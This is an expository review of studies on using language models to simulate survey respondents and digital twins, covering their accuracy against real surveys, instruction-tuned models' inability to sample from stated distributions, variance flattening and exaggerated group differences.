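A *digital twin* is a simulated user built from one person's recorded data. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI voice agent interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and their views on society. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The paper first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and the researchers have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5.

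Opus received different information about each person in different conditions, but never their answer to the question it had to predict.

| Information given to Opus | Same answer as the person | As a share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% | 87% |
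| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| *The person, two weeks later* | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column divides each accuracy by 79.5%, because people don't always repeat their own answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports the original 2024 results as these ratios, about 85% for interviews and 70% for demographic facts. The simulations based on interviews therefore gave the right answer less than 85% of the time.

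Demographic facts added very little. Personas built from them agreed with the actual person 61% of the time, and giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have been right almost as often (59.3%). The personas agreed more often (75%) with a simulation that had no information about the person. A prior from a short demographic persona is therefore mostly the model's general expectation, with a small adjustment. Twins built from interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the simulation that had no information (64%).

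The interviews don't have to be long. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The topics covered matter more. The transcripts contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. If the neighbour never mentioned his health, his interview might reveal little about his view of antibiotics. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, so the method is most practical when an evaluator can reuse the twins for many questions. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, which develops such simulations.

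The Twin-2K-500 dataset, made for building digital twins, contains more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 people. Pew Research Center has also tested digital twins.

### Training on people's answers

In all these methods, the model itself stays the same and only the prompt changes. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on people's answers. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, assembled a dataset called SubPOP, whose training part has 3,229 questions from Pew surveys. Each example gives the model a group $g$, such as people living in the southern United States, and a question $q$. The training then adjusts the model's probabilities for the answer options, $p_\theta$, towards the real shares, $p_H$, by reducing the average of

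$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_H(\cdot\mid q,g)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,g)\big).$$

Because the human distribution comes first, this KL divergence is large when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose. Training therefore discourages the model from putting all its probability on one option.

To test the result, Suh and colleagues measured how much probability would have to move along the answer scale, and how far, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. On Pew questions outside the training data, the best prompt for Llama 3 70B had an error of 0.138, and fine-tuning reduced it to 0.094. For comparison, giving every option an equal share would have an error of 0.178, and a random resample of the real respondents had an error of 0.031. Fine-tuning also helped on the General Social Survey, a survey from another institution that was not in the training data.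 Without fine-tuning, the prompt's wording made a large difference to the error. Instructing the same model to answer "as if you currently reside in the South", and similarly for other groups, gave an error of 0.209, which is worse than equal shares.

Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the interviews and answers of other participants. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, the highest in their study. With only demographic facts as input, the fine-tuned model reached 62.2%, so training did not make up for knowing little about the person. Decision trees, which use no language model, reached 72.6% from demographic facts and other survey answers. Both methods learned from other people's answers to the same question they were predicting. An evaluator scoring a reply about a new claim wouldn't have those answers.

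### Turning an answer into a probability

Argyle and colleagues read their probabilities directly from the model. To find the chance of a vote for Trump, they added up the probabilities of "Donald", "Trump" and their variants, did the same for his opponent, and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. If the Trump tokens totaled 30% and the Clinton tokens 20%, the chance of a Trump vote would be 60%. This method needs only one call to the model, but the provider has to reveal the token probabilities.

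The evaluator can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask many personas once each, as Sun and colleagues did. In a variant called semantic similarity rating, the model answers in free text. A program then compares the meaning of each answer with reference statements, one for each point on a rating scale, and converts the similarities into a distribution over the scale. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the method's rankings of personal-care products by people's intention to buy them reached about 90% of human test-retest reliability (the consistency expected from repeating a survey) across 57 surveys. This result concerns ranking products, which is easier than estimating one person's belief.

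A third option is to ask the model to state the probability, as in the prompt about the neighbour, or to predict how a whole group's answers would divide. If models sampled their answers in proportion to the probabilities they state, asking for a probability would give the same result as counting sampled answers, apart from random variation.

### Why the sampled answers and the stated distribution differ

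Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this on models trained to follow instructions, as nearly all chat assistants are. In the simplest experiments, which involved no opinions, they gave GPT-4o a distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and asked for one draw from it. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, and when they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. When they told it to give 1 half the time, 5 half the time and never 2, 3 or 4, it always gave 1.

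Random numbers had the same problem. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, GPT-4o answered 37 in 52% of calls.

The model's token probabilities were just as lopsided. For the 70/30 request, the odds in favour of the top answer were about 2.5 million to one. If an evaluator used those probabilities as a prior, the less likely answer would have a surprisal of 21 bits, instead of the 1.7 bits that correspond to 30%. Raising the temperature setting evens out the probabilities before the model draws a token, but restoring the 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

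Jang and colleagues then compared ten prompts on five target distributions. They measured error by *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A plain request for one draw per call gave an average error of 0.52. Several corrections, such as naming the bias and giving examples, brought it no lower than 0.43. But the error was 0.03 when GPT-4o listed 20 draws in one call, or stated the probabilities for ordinary software to draw from.

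The list worked because GPT-4o generated it as a whole. For a fair coin, it tended to alternate heads and tails, and the order of the items was nearly the same in every list. When the researchers asked for a one-item list, the original failure returned.

A chain-of-thought prompt, which has the model write out intermediate steps, did hardly better than a plain request, with an average error of 0.48. On one task, the prompt had GPT-4o choose a number $u$ between 0 and 1, then answer A if $u$ was below 0.7 and B otherwise. This procedure is correct if $u$ is random, but GPT-4o's values all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A. On two of the five tasks, the final answer also usually didn't match the number GPT-4o had just written.

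The researchers attribute much of the problem to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They compared three small models with the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions, and the average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. In OLMo 2, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training, the error grew at every stage, from 0.24 to 0.44. More training on code, without instructions, did not increase Qwen's error. Assistant training probably increases the error because rewarding a single best answer teaches a model to repeat that answer.

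In these comparisons, the untuned models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned ones saw none, which could have widened the gap. A further test removed this difference by keeping the prompt fixed and adding the instruction training to the model's weights in increasing amounts. The error still rose as more was added. The evidence about the cause comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it does not show which part of the training is responsible. The untuned models also had large errors on two of the five targets.

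The failure also varies between assistants. In the random-number test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in every call, while GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, appeared in only 11% of calls. All five additional models tested had errors of at most 0.05 when they wrote lists.

### The same gap in survey answers

Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from Pew surveys. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 personas with six demographic traits, and the pooled answers had an error of 0.46 against the real results. When GPT-4o instead estimated the whole population's distribution in one call, with no persona, the error was 0.22. Giving the personas the traits of people who had actually answered each question didn't help, as the error was 0.48. On the 25 questions where the direct estimates were worst, their error was still lower, at 0.34 compared with 0.49 for the pooled answers.

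When the researchers put the same question to the same persona 50 times, the answer never changed in 57% of cases. This consistency may be realistic, since real people also tend to repeat their answers. Participants in Park and colleagues' study repeated theirs 80% of the time after two weeks, although their interview-based twins did so 96% of the time. The larger problem is that real people who share all six of a persona's traits still disagree, and a model that gives one fixed answer for each profile removes that disagreement.

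The stated distributions may also have succeeded because GPT-4o's training data included some of Pew's published results. Evaluators most need simulation for claims that nobody has polled, but Jang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify a stated distribution in advance for a new population without survey data.

### Asking for a usable prior

For a single simulated user, these results suggest that asking for a probability is better than counting true-or-false answers. Suppose the neighbour's persona assigns a 20% probability to the claim that antibiotics do nothing for a cold, and an evaluator asks 20 times whether the claim is true. Faithful sampling would produce about four "true" answers, but a model that always gives the most likely answer would produce none. The formula from *AutoDiscovery*, which adds 1 to each count, would then put the prior at 4.5%. The surprisal of the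 true reply would rise from 2.32 bits to 4.46, making the reply look far more informative than it was.

Asking for a number avoids that error, but the number may still be wrong. Jang and colleagues tested stated shares of survey answers and did not compare any persona's stated degree of belief with a real person's.

An evaluator who needs many simulated users with different beliefs could ask the model once how those beliefs are distributed, for example what share of a group would rate the claim below 10% likely, what share between 10% and 20%, and so on. Ordinary software could then draw a starting belief for each simulated user from that distribution and write it into the persona. This applies the method that worked in the 70/30 experiment.

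Some evaluations need each persona to give its own answer, for instance because the persona will later hold a conversation. For these, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the answer options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the error on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36 with no additional calls. The correlation between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans also rose from 0.57 to 0.68, so the added variety was more than noise. Varying only the spacing, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect.

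## Do simulated beliefs match those of real demographic groups?

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' survey answers with those of American demographic groups. Its benchmark, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) reports that the study measured the gap between models' and people's answers by the *1-Wasserstein distance*. Like Suh and colleagues' measure, this distance depends on how many answers would have to move along the scale, and how far, for the two sets to match. On a four-point scale, moving 10% of the answers from "strongly agree" to "agree" gives a distance of 0.1, and moving them to "strongly disagree" gives 0.3.

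Wang (2026) notes in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* that models trained on human feedback gave answers closest to those of wealthier, more educated and politically liberal Americans. An evaluator who asks for a prior without describing the user may therefore get one closer to the beliefs of these groups than to those of other Americans. Later studies added personas and checked whether the answers shifted to match those of the people described.

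### Matching an average, a group or a person

Simulated beliefs can match the average of a whole population, the averages of the groups within it, or the beliefs of each person. If an evaluator simulates only the nurse, who gives the claim about antibiotics a 98% chance of being true, and her neighbour, who gives it 20%, their average is 59%.

| Simulated priors | Surprisal for nurse | Surprisal for neighbour | Average |
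|---|---|---|---|
| Right for each person (98% and 20%) | 0.03 bits | 2.32 bits | 1.18 bits |
| Right values, wrong people (20% and 98%) | 2.32 bits | 0.03 bits | 1.18 bits |
| Right average only (59% and 59%) | 0.76 bits | 0.76 bits | 0.76 bits |

To score a reply for one user, the evaluator needs that user's prior, so the simulation has to match individuals. To compare two assistants' average surprisal across a population, the simulation only needs the right mix of priors, even if it assigns them to the wrong people. For scores that also depend on the posterior, this works only if people with the same prior react to the reply in the same way. If the assistants adapt their replies to each user, it matters again which user has which prior.

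A correct group average is enough for either purpose only if nearly everyone in the group believes the same thing. Most nurses may be about as sure as this one, so their average may work well, but the average for men of 58 probably wouldn't work for the neighbour.

### Pew's digital twins

Pew Research Center tested whether digital twins could reproduce three of its own surveys, from January, March and April 2026. It built a twin for each participant it included, with 6,700 in January, 3,398 in March and 4,981 in April. Each twin's prompt contained the person's demographic details, recent votes, ideology, religious attendance and 71 answers from a political survey they had taken in 2025, which is more than most evaluators of AI assistants know about a user. GPT-5.1 also wrote an "expert reflection" on each profile, listing what a social scientist might infer from it. The twin then took the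 survey one question at a time, in the same language and order as the real person, with its earlier answers kept in the prompt.

Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated percentages differed from the real ones by an average of 12 points, according to *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026). Sampling error in surveys of this size accounts for only about two points. The errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to give some answers almost unanimously. For example, 98% of them said that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two, compared with 42% of real adults (Pew Research Center, *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion*,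 2026).

Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) breaks down several answers about current events by party. Each cell in the table below gives the real percentage followed by the simulated one. Each party includes people who only lean towards it.

| | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Donald Trump's job performance (April) | 34 → 46 | 5 → 8 | 69 → 88 |
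| Find it acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces | 38 → 17 | 11 → 1 | 67 → 35 |
| Approve of U.S. strikes against Iran | 36 → 48 | 9 → 9 | 67 → 93 |
| Think the U.S. is doing enough to prevent civilian casualties | 41 → 51 | 19 → 10 | 65 → 94 |
| Think the conflict will make Iranians worse off | 36 → 55 | 56 → 94 | 17 → 13 |

On the strikes, the twins were exactly right about Democrats but 26 points off for Republicans, which the overall figure doesn't show. Exaggerated party loyalty explains the results on the three Iran questions better than Pew's description, which is that the twins overstated public support for the conflict. That description doesn't fit the last row, where too many twins thought the war would harm Iranians. The simulated parties differed by 81 points on whether Iranians would be worse off, compared with 39 points for the real parties. On face coverings,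 however, the twins understated the difference between the parties.

An error of this size can change how informative a reply appears. Suppose an assistant tells a Democrat that the conflict will make Iranians worse off. If the evaluator treats the share of Democrats who agree as each Democrat's credence, the claim's surprisal is 0.84 bits with the real figure and 0.09 bits with the simulated one. With the simulated figure, the reply would seem to repeat what Democrats already thought, although 44% of them had not held that view.

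The twins also did not track changes in opinion. Trump's real approval rating fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while the simulated rating was 46% both times. His rating had last been that high in Pew's polls in February 2025. An evaluator who reused January's poll in April would have been 3 points off instead of 12. Pew notes that misses were especially common, though not universal, for events after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which its training data end. But the average error was also 12 points on more than 120 questions that Pew had asked in earlier surveys, regardless of how much opinion had changed.

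The 12-point figure is weak evidence about beliefs such as the neighbour's, because most of the questions were political. It also comes from simulating individuals, and Pew acknowledges that asking a model for a group's overall percentages usually gives more accurate results. Jang and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o. Pew simulated individuals because it wanted separate answers for each twin, so that it could see where the errors came from. An evaluator who needs only a group's average could probably do better than 12 points by asking for it directly.

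### Two models, two different publics

Pew ran the January survey with both GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The average errors were similar, at 13.3 points for GPT and 11.4 for Opus, but Pew found that the two models' twins gave very different pictures of the public. All of GPT's twins were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 70% of Opus's twins and 69% of real respondents. On whether most big issues have clear solutions, 57% of GPT's twins agreed, close to the real figure of 56%, while only 25% of Opus's twins did.

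The models also differed in how strongly their simulated Trump voters approved of him. Among real Trump voters, 65% approved very strongly and 19% less strongly. The figures were 88% and 9% with GPT, and 46% and 53% with Opus. For Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, even the majority view depended on the model. Among real Republicans, 74% viewed him favourably. So did 85% of Opus's simulated Republicans, but 63% of GPT's viewed him unfavourably. If an assistant praised Kennedy to these simulated users, an evaluator would find that it mostly confirmed their views with Opus and mostly challenged them with GPT.

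Opus came closer on abortion, but only on total support. It estimated that 62% of adults thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases, and the real figure was 60%. However, 11% of real adults wanted abortion to be illegal in all cases, while none of Opus's simulated twins did. Scoring a reply that argues for an exception to a ban with these twins would therefore leave out the people most opposed to it.

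Pew Research Center's *Different models get different questions correct* lists 23 questions from January on which at least one of the two models had an average error of 5 points or less. Both models were that accurate on only one question, which asked whether people had a retirement account. One model was also within 5 points on the question about officers' face coverings, which the twins in the table above missed by 21 points. Testing a simulator on a few questions therefore says little about how accurate it will be on the next one, and a good result from one model does not show that another will do well. Pew expects that newer models may reduce the average error.

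### What a country's name contributes

If a model relied heavily on a single label in the profile, one would expect exaggerated party gaps like those in Pew's results. Wang used the European Social Survey to test whether models rely this way on a person's country. Wang simulated the answers of 685 people from each of 30 countries to 42 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, health and religion. The two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, are much smaller than Pew's.

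For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the simulated and real averages across the 30 countries. A correlation of 1 means the averages rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The study then varied how much information Qwen was given about each person.

| Basis for the simulated answers | Median correlation across questions |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
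| Gender, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| Country alone | 0.52 |
| All 20 personal details, including country | 0.44 |
| No language model: average of neighbouring countries' real answers | 0.55 |

Naming the country produced nearly all of the match, and adding income, education or politics brought no consistent improvement. Naming the wrong country made the match with the person's real country worse than naming none, which confirms that the name affected the answers. Wang concludes that the model has one expectation for each country and hardly adjusts it for the person described. The data are not enough to tell whether that expectation comes from survey results the model has absorbed or from national stereotypes.

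A correlation can also be high when every average is wrong, because adding the same error to every average doesn't change it. After Wang put all the questions on a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average estimate for a country was typically off by 0.18. The average for neighbouring countries was off by only 0.056, and was more accurate than the model on 41 of the 42 questions. Where nearby groups have real survey data, using their figures may give a better prior than simulation, but this doesn't help with claims that nobody has polled anywhere.

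Pooling questions with different answer scales can make a simulator look more accurate than it is. When Wang pooled all the questions and countries, the correlation rose to 0.82. Much of that correlation arises because questions with a 0–10 scale have higher averages than questions with a 1–4 scale, in both the simulated and the real data. A model can reproduce this difference without any information about the countries.

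On 11 questions, the model ranked the countries backwards. The correlation was worst, at −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On ten of the 11, a higher number meant less of the thing asked about. The survey's participants saw what each end of the scale meant, but the model's prompt for these questions gave only a range such as 1–5. In a further experiment with 22 questions, Wang labelled both ends in words, and including the country name then improved the match on most of the reversed questions instead of worsening it. An evaluator who asks for a belief from 0 to 100 should likewise state that 0 means certainly false and 100 means certainly true, because a simulated user's firm belief could otherwise be scored as firm disbelief.

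Wang's prompts were all in English and described party support in general terms, without naming any country's parties. Either choice may have made the simulated beliefs less like those of the real groups, and larger models might do better.

### Predicting one person's answers

Within each country, the answers of Wang's simulated people barely correlated with those of the real people whose details they were given (the median correlation was at most 0.03). An ordinary regression using five demographic facts reached 0.21, so the details contained some information that the models didn't use. Rerunning the simulation showed that 95% of the variation among simulated people from the same country was random.

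A closer match on average answers did not predict a closer match on individual answers. Across the 42 questions, the simulated averages correlated with the real ones at 0.91 for Switzerland and 0.75 for Israel. But the correlation among individuals was 0.014 for Switzerland and 0.077 for Israel.

These results are compatible with the 60% accuracy that Park and colleagues obtained from demographic personas, because always choosing the most common answer was right 59% of the time in that study. A correlation within a country rises only if the simulation distinguishes people who hold a view more strongly from those who hold it less strongly. Richer descriptions, such as Park and colleagues' interviews, help but don't close the gap. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reported on a new study in which digital twins still failed to replicate the views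 of the people they were modelled on.

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a more favourable view in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*. They used a survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. Three language models received each person's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, then predicted that person's answers to 14 other questions. For comparison, the researchers trained a random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, on about 960 other people's answers to the question it had to predict.

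| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% |
| Regression on demographic facts | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest | 58.3% |

Ku and colleagues emphasize that Qwen came within about six points of the random forest, or roughly 90% of its accuracy, without any training examples. This is useful for scoring replies because a random forest can't be trained on a claim that no survey has asked about, whereas a language model can still attempt a prediction. Qwen and gpt-oss also preserved more of the variety in people's answers. The spread of their predictions was about 85% of the real spread on average, compared with 72% for the random forest.

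The 90% figure makes the gap look smaller than it is, because giving everyone the most common answer already achieves 80% of the random forest's accuracy. The random forest beat that baseline by 11.7 points and Qwen beat it by 5.5, a little under half as much. The prompts also told the models what share of the population gave each answer, and every question they had to predict had at least one closely related question among the 28. An evaluator with a new claim would have no population figures and perhaps no related answers. Ku and colleagues say the gain over the most common answer is of modest practical use for predicting individuals, and they consider the accuracy too low to replace a survey.

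Accuracy depended heavily on the topic. When the models predicted which party a person thought best at improving welfare, they were right 67% of the time, slightly more often than the random forest. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, they were right 23% of the time, against 56% for the random forest. Ku and colleagues attribute this mainly to the question's 11-point scale, which makes exact agreement harder, but the random forest was predicting answers on the same scale. They also suggest that safety training makes models hedge on sensitive subjects. When they tested this by removing the models' tendency to refuse requests, Gemma's accuracy on the independence question rose from 12% to 18.5%, but gpt-oss's fell from 28% to 19%, so the explanation doesn't hold for every model.

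The models did best on opinions closely tied to party. Similarly, GPT-3 predicted votes best for strong partisans in Argyle and colleagues' study. Simulation is therefore more promising for prior beliefs about partisan claims than for those about antibiotics.

### When the answers match but the people do not

A simulation can match a group's percentages on every question and still combine beliefs in ways that no real member does. Suppose half of a group believes both that antibiotics kill viruses and that they cure colds, and the other half believes neither. If a simulation assigns the two beliefs independently, half the simulated people will hold each one, matching the real group. But a quarter will believe that antibiotics cure colds without killing viruses, which no real member believes. A reply explaining that antibiotics don't kill viruses might correct both beliefs in the real people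 who hold them. It wouldn't change the beliefs of that simulated quarter, so the evaluator would underestimate the reply's effect on the real group.

Kumagae and Kaneko developed a measure that can detect this problem. They represent each person by their answers to 100 questions and find the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated one. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, which shows how far the simulation is from the people it covers worst while ignoring the most extreme cases. Dividing by the same quantity among real people gives the *respondent coverage gap*:

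$$\text{RCG}=\frac{d^{95}_{\text{human}\to\text{simulated}}}{d^{95}_{\text{human}\to\text{human}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the simulated sample covers real people as well as another human sample would. Higher values mean the simulated sample leaves some people without a close counterpart.

| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey (U.S.) | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
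| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of how pairs of answers go together | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the real percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

All six language models did worse than independent draws, which ignore every connection between a person's answers. The two statistical methods had an advantage because they used real answers from the group, while the language models had only its demographic traits. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore present them as reference points rather than competing methods. When they adjusted the models' answers to match the real percentages on every question, the gap fell to 1.13–1.15 on the first survey and 1.18–1.23 on the second, which is better than independent draws. The models still combined answers less realistically than the statistical model of pairs, so wrong percentages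 were only part of the problem.

The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B produced people who resembled typical respondents but missed the unusual ones. On the election survey, Qwen3.5 9B produced combinations of answers far from those of any real participant. Simulating more people improved the match only slowly. Even with 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that ratio had gaps between 1.09 and 1.13 on a subset of the World Values Survey. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as independent draws on the election survey.

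In the main tests, the prompt for each question included at most three of the simulated person's earlier answers. Including all of them reduced the gap for every model on both surveys, but never below the gap for the statistical model of pairs. An evaluator who scores a reply on several related claims should therefore ask each simulated user about them in one continuous session, so that earlier answers, such as one about viruses, can influence later ones, such as one about colds.

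## Why do simulated people disagree less than real ones, and how does that distort the score?

A simulated group can have the right average belief and still contain too little disagreement. *Variance flattening* is the tendency of simulated respondents to differ from one another less than real people do. *Variance*, the usual measure of disagreement, is the average squared distance between each person's answer and the overall average. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, is in the same units as the answers. Some studies of flattening report variance and others report standard deviation, and the two give very different figures. For example, a simulation that keeps half the standard deviation keeps only a quarter of the variance.

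### Disagreement within groups and between them

When people belong to groups, the total variance has two parts. If $Y$ is a person's belief and $G$ is their group,

$$\text{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y\mid G)\big]+\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid G]\big).$$

The first part is the variance within groups, which is how much members of the same group differ from each other. The second is the variance between groups, which depends on how far apart the group averages are. A simulation can shrink the first and exaggerate the second at the same time. The table below uses made-up beliefs about the claim that antibiotics do nothing for a cold, in a population where half the people have a degree.

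| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| People without a degree | Half 10% sure, half 70% | Half 20% sure, half 40% |
| Graduates | Half 30% sure, half 90% | Half 60% sure, half 80% |
| Variance within groups | 900 | 100 |
| Variance between groups | 100 | 400 |
| Total variance | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of variance between groups | 10% | 80% |

The simulated people disagree less overall than the real ones, and their education predicts their beliefs far better. An evaluator who checked only the average belief would miss both errors, because the average is 50% in both populations.

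### How much disagreement goes missing

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*. They had the 2023 version of ChatGPT play 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies and rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated ratings varied too little. Real partisans rated their own party about 55 points above the other party, with a standard deviation of 31. For simulated partisans, the gap was about 60 points, with a standard deviation of 16. A researcher planning a survey to test whether this gap had grown since 2012 would have recruited 33 partisans based on the simulated figures, but would have needed nearly ten times as many based on the real ones.

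In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) looked for the same problem in free text. They compared answers from 3,200 participants with answers from four models, including GPT-4, told to speak as members of 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. The questions ranged from what it is like to be a woman in America to whether a message is offensive. For each question and group, they collected 100 answers from people and 100 from each model.

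The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every group and on nearly every measure, including how far apart the answers were in meaning. Asked about life as a non-binary person, the models often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored, while real participants also wrote about using several sets of pronouns. When the researchers reduced each answer to a point on a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three points. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because people placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers.

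Newer models have not removed the problem. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporeans from the World Values Survey, simulating each person 30 times from 14 demographic facts. In "slow" sampling, the model receives one question or a small block of questions per call and starts afresh each time. In "fast" sampling, it answers the whole questionnaire for one persona in a single call. Eight of the 27 questions were about the effects of immigration, such as whether it increases crime, and the other 19 were about whether acts such as divorce or taking bribes are justifiable.

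The simulated averages were off by about 0.4 of a human standard deviation, which Lam and colleagues consider moderately faithful. The spread of answers was much less accurate. On average, slow sampling kept 24% of the human standard deviation and fast sampling kept 23%. Squaring the slow-sampling figure for each question and then averaging gives about 10% of the human variance. On eight questions, the simulated people all gave the same answer. For example, they all said that claiming government benefits without being entitled to them is never justifiable, a score of 1 out of 10, while the real average was 2.5. Disagreement was most realistic on the question about homosexuality, where slow sampling kept 70% of the standard deviation and fast sampling kept 66%.

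Fast sampling cost half as much and took about a seventh of the time, so it may be the better choice for an evaluator who accepts these errors. It lists one person's answers to many questions, which may explain why it didn't produce more variety. GPT-4o could reproduce a distribution when Jang and colleagues had it list 20 draws in one call, but those draws were all answers to the same question.

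Some of the missing variance may just be noise, since Park and colleagues found that people don't always repeat their own answers. An evaluator wants a prior that reflects differences in belief, not this inconsistency. But noise is unlikely to account for nine-tenths of the variance.

Pew Research Center found the same lack of variety in its digital twins. On 47% of the questions, there was at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened with real respondents. The twins tended to avoid the ends of a scale. For example, 92% chose one of the two middle answers when asked how well "keeps his promises" describes Donald Trump, compared with 43% of real adults. But for most of the 13 national issues they were asked about, the twins were more likely than real adults to choose "very big problem". They also sometimes converged on a view that few people held. For example, 77% said that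 Canada's influence in the world had been getting weaker, compared with 23% of real adults. Their answers about their own lives were also too uniform, with 1% saying they had visited ten or more foreign countries, compared with 13% of real adults.

### Caricatures as well as flat groups

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) argue that on attitudes linked to identity, models exaggerate the differences between groups rather than flatten them. They measured $\eta^2$ (eta squared), the share of total variance that lies between groups (last row of the table above). In the General Social Survey, political views account for about 10% of the variance in people's attitudes to gender roles. Among simulated people, they accounted for 60% to 69%. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models.

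These are the most extreme cases. Across all the questions, the median excess was usually between 3 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. It was no smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper and less capable model.

The ratio $\eta^2$ also rises when members of the same group become more alike, so a high value does not rule out flattening. If the made-up simulation had kept the real group averages of 40% and 60% and only reduced the variance within groups, education's share would still have risen from 10% to 50%. The gaps between groups are better evidence of exaggeration, because they were two to four times as wide in the simulations as in reality. Chance may have contributed, since the simulated gaps came from about 100 people per question and the real ones from the full surveys, and the largest gap in a small sample tends to be too wide. Still,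 Bisbee and colleagues also found exaggerated differences between the parties and a narrower spread within them, so an evaluator should expect both errors.

Simulated users don't always exaggerate the differences between groups. Pew's twins understated the difference between the parties on whether immigration officers may cover their faces, and in the study of 30 European countries, most personal details hardly changed the simulated answers. The exaggeration is probably greatest for labels with a strong public stereotype, such as "Democrat" or "Republican".

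A simulated group may also hold the beliefs that outsiders attribute to it. Wang and colleagues asked some participants to answer as members of a group they did not belong to, then checked whether language models' answers were closer to these imitations or to what members said about themselves. They made 24 comparisons per identity on the question of what life is like for the group, using six measures for each of four models. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 gave its views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive. If it extends to factual beliefs, a simulated patient might hold the beliefs that doctors attribute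 to patients.

### Why it happens

Wang and colleagues argue that simulated people disagree less because training penalizes a model according to the surprisal of each next word, which rewards common answers at the expense of rare ones. This explanation is incomplete, because average surprisal is lowest when a model gives every answer its true probability. A model that assigned 98% to an answer whose true probability was 42% would be penalized. Their explanation for the outsiders' view has better support. Text on the web rarely identifies its author's race or disability, and a phrase such as "a Black woman" often comes from someone else writing about her. People's names, however, often appear with what they wrote. When the researchers replaced the labels "Black man" and "Black woman" with typical names, the answers usually moved closer to those of real members of the groups, though this worked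 less well for White names.

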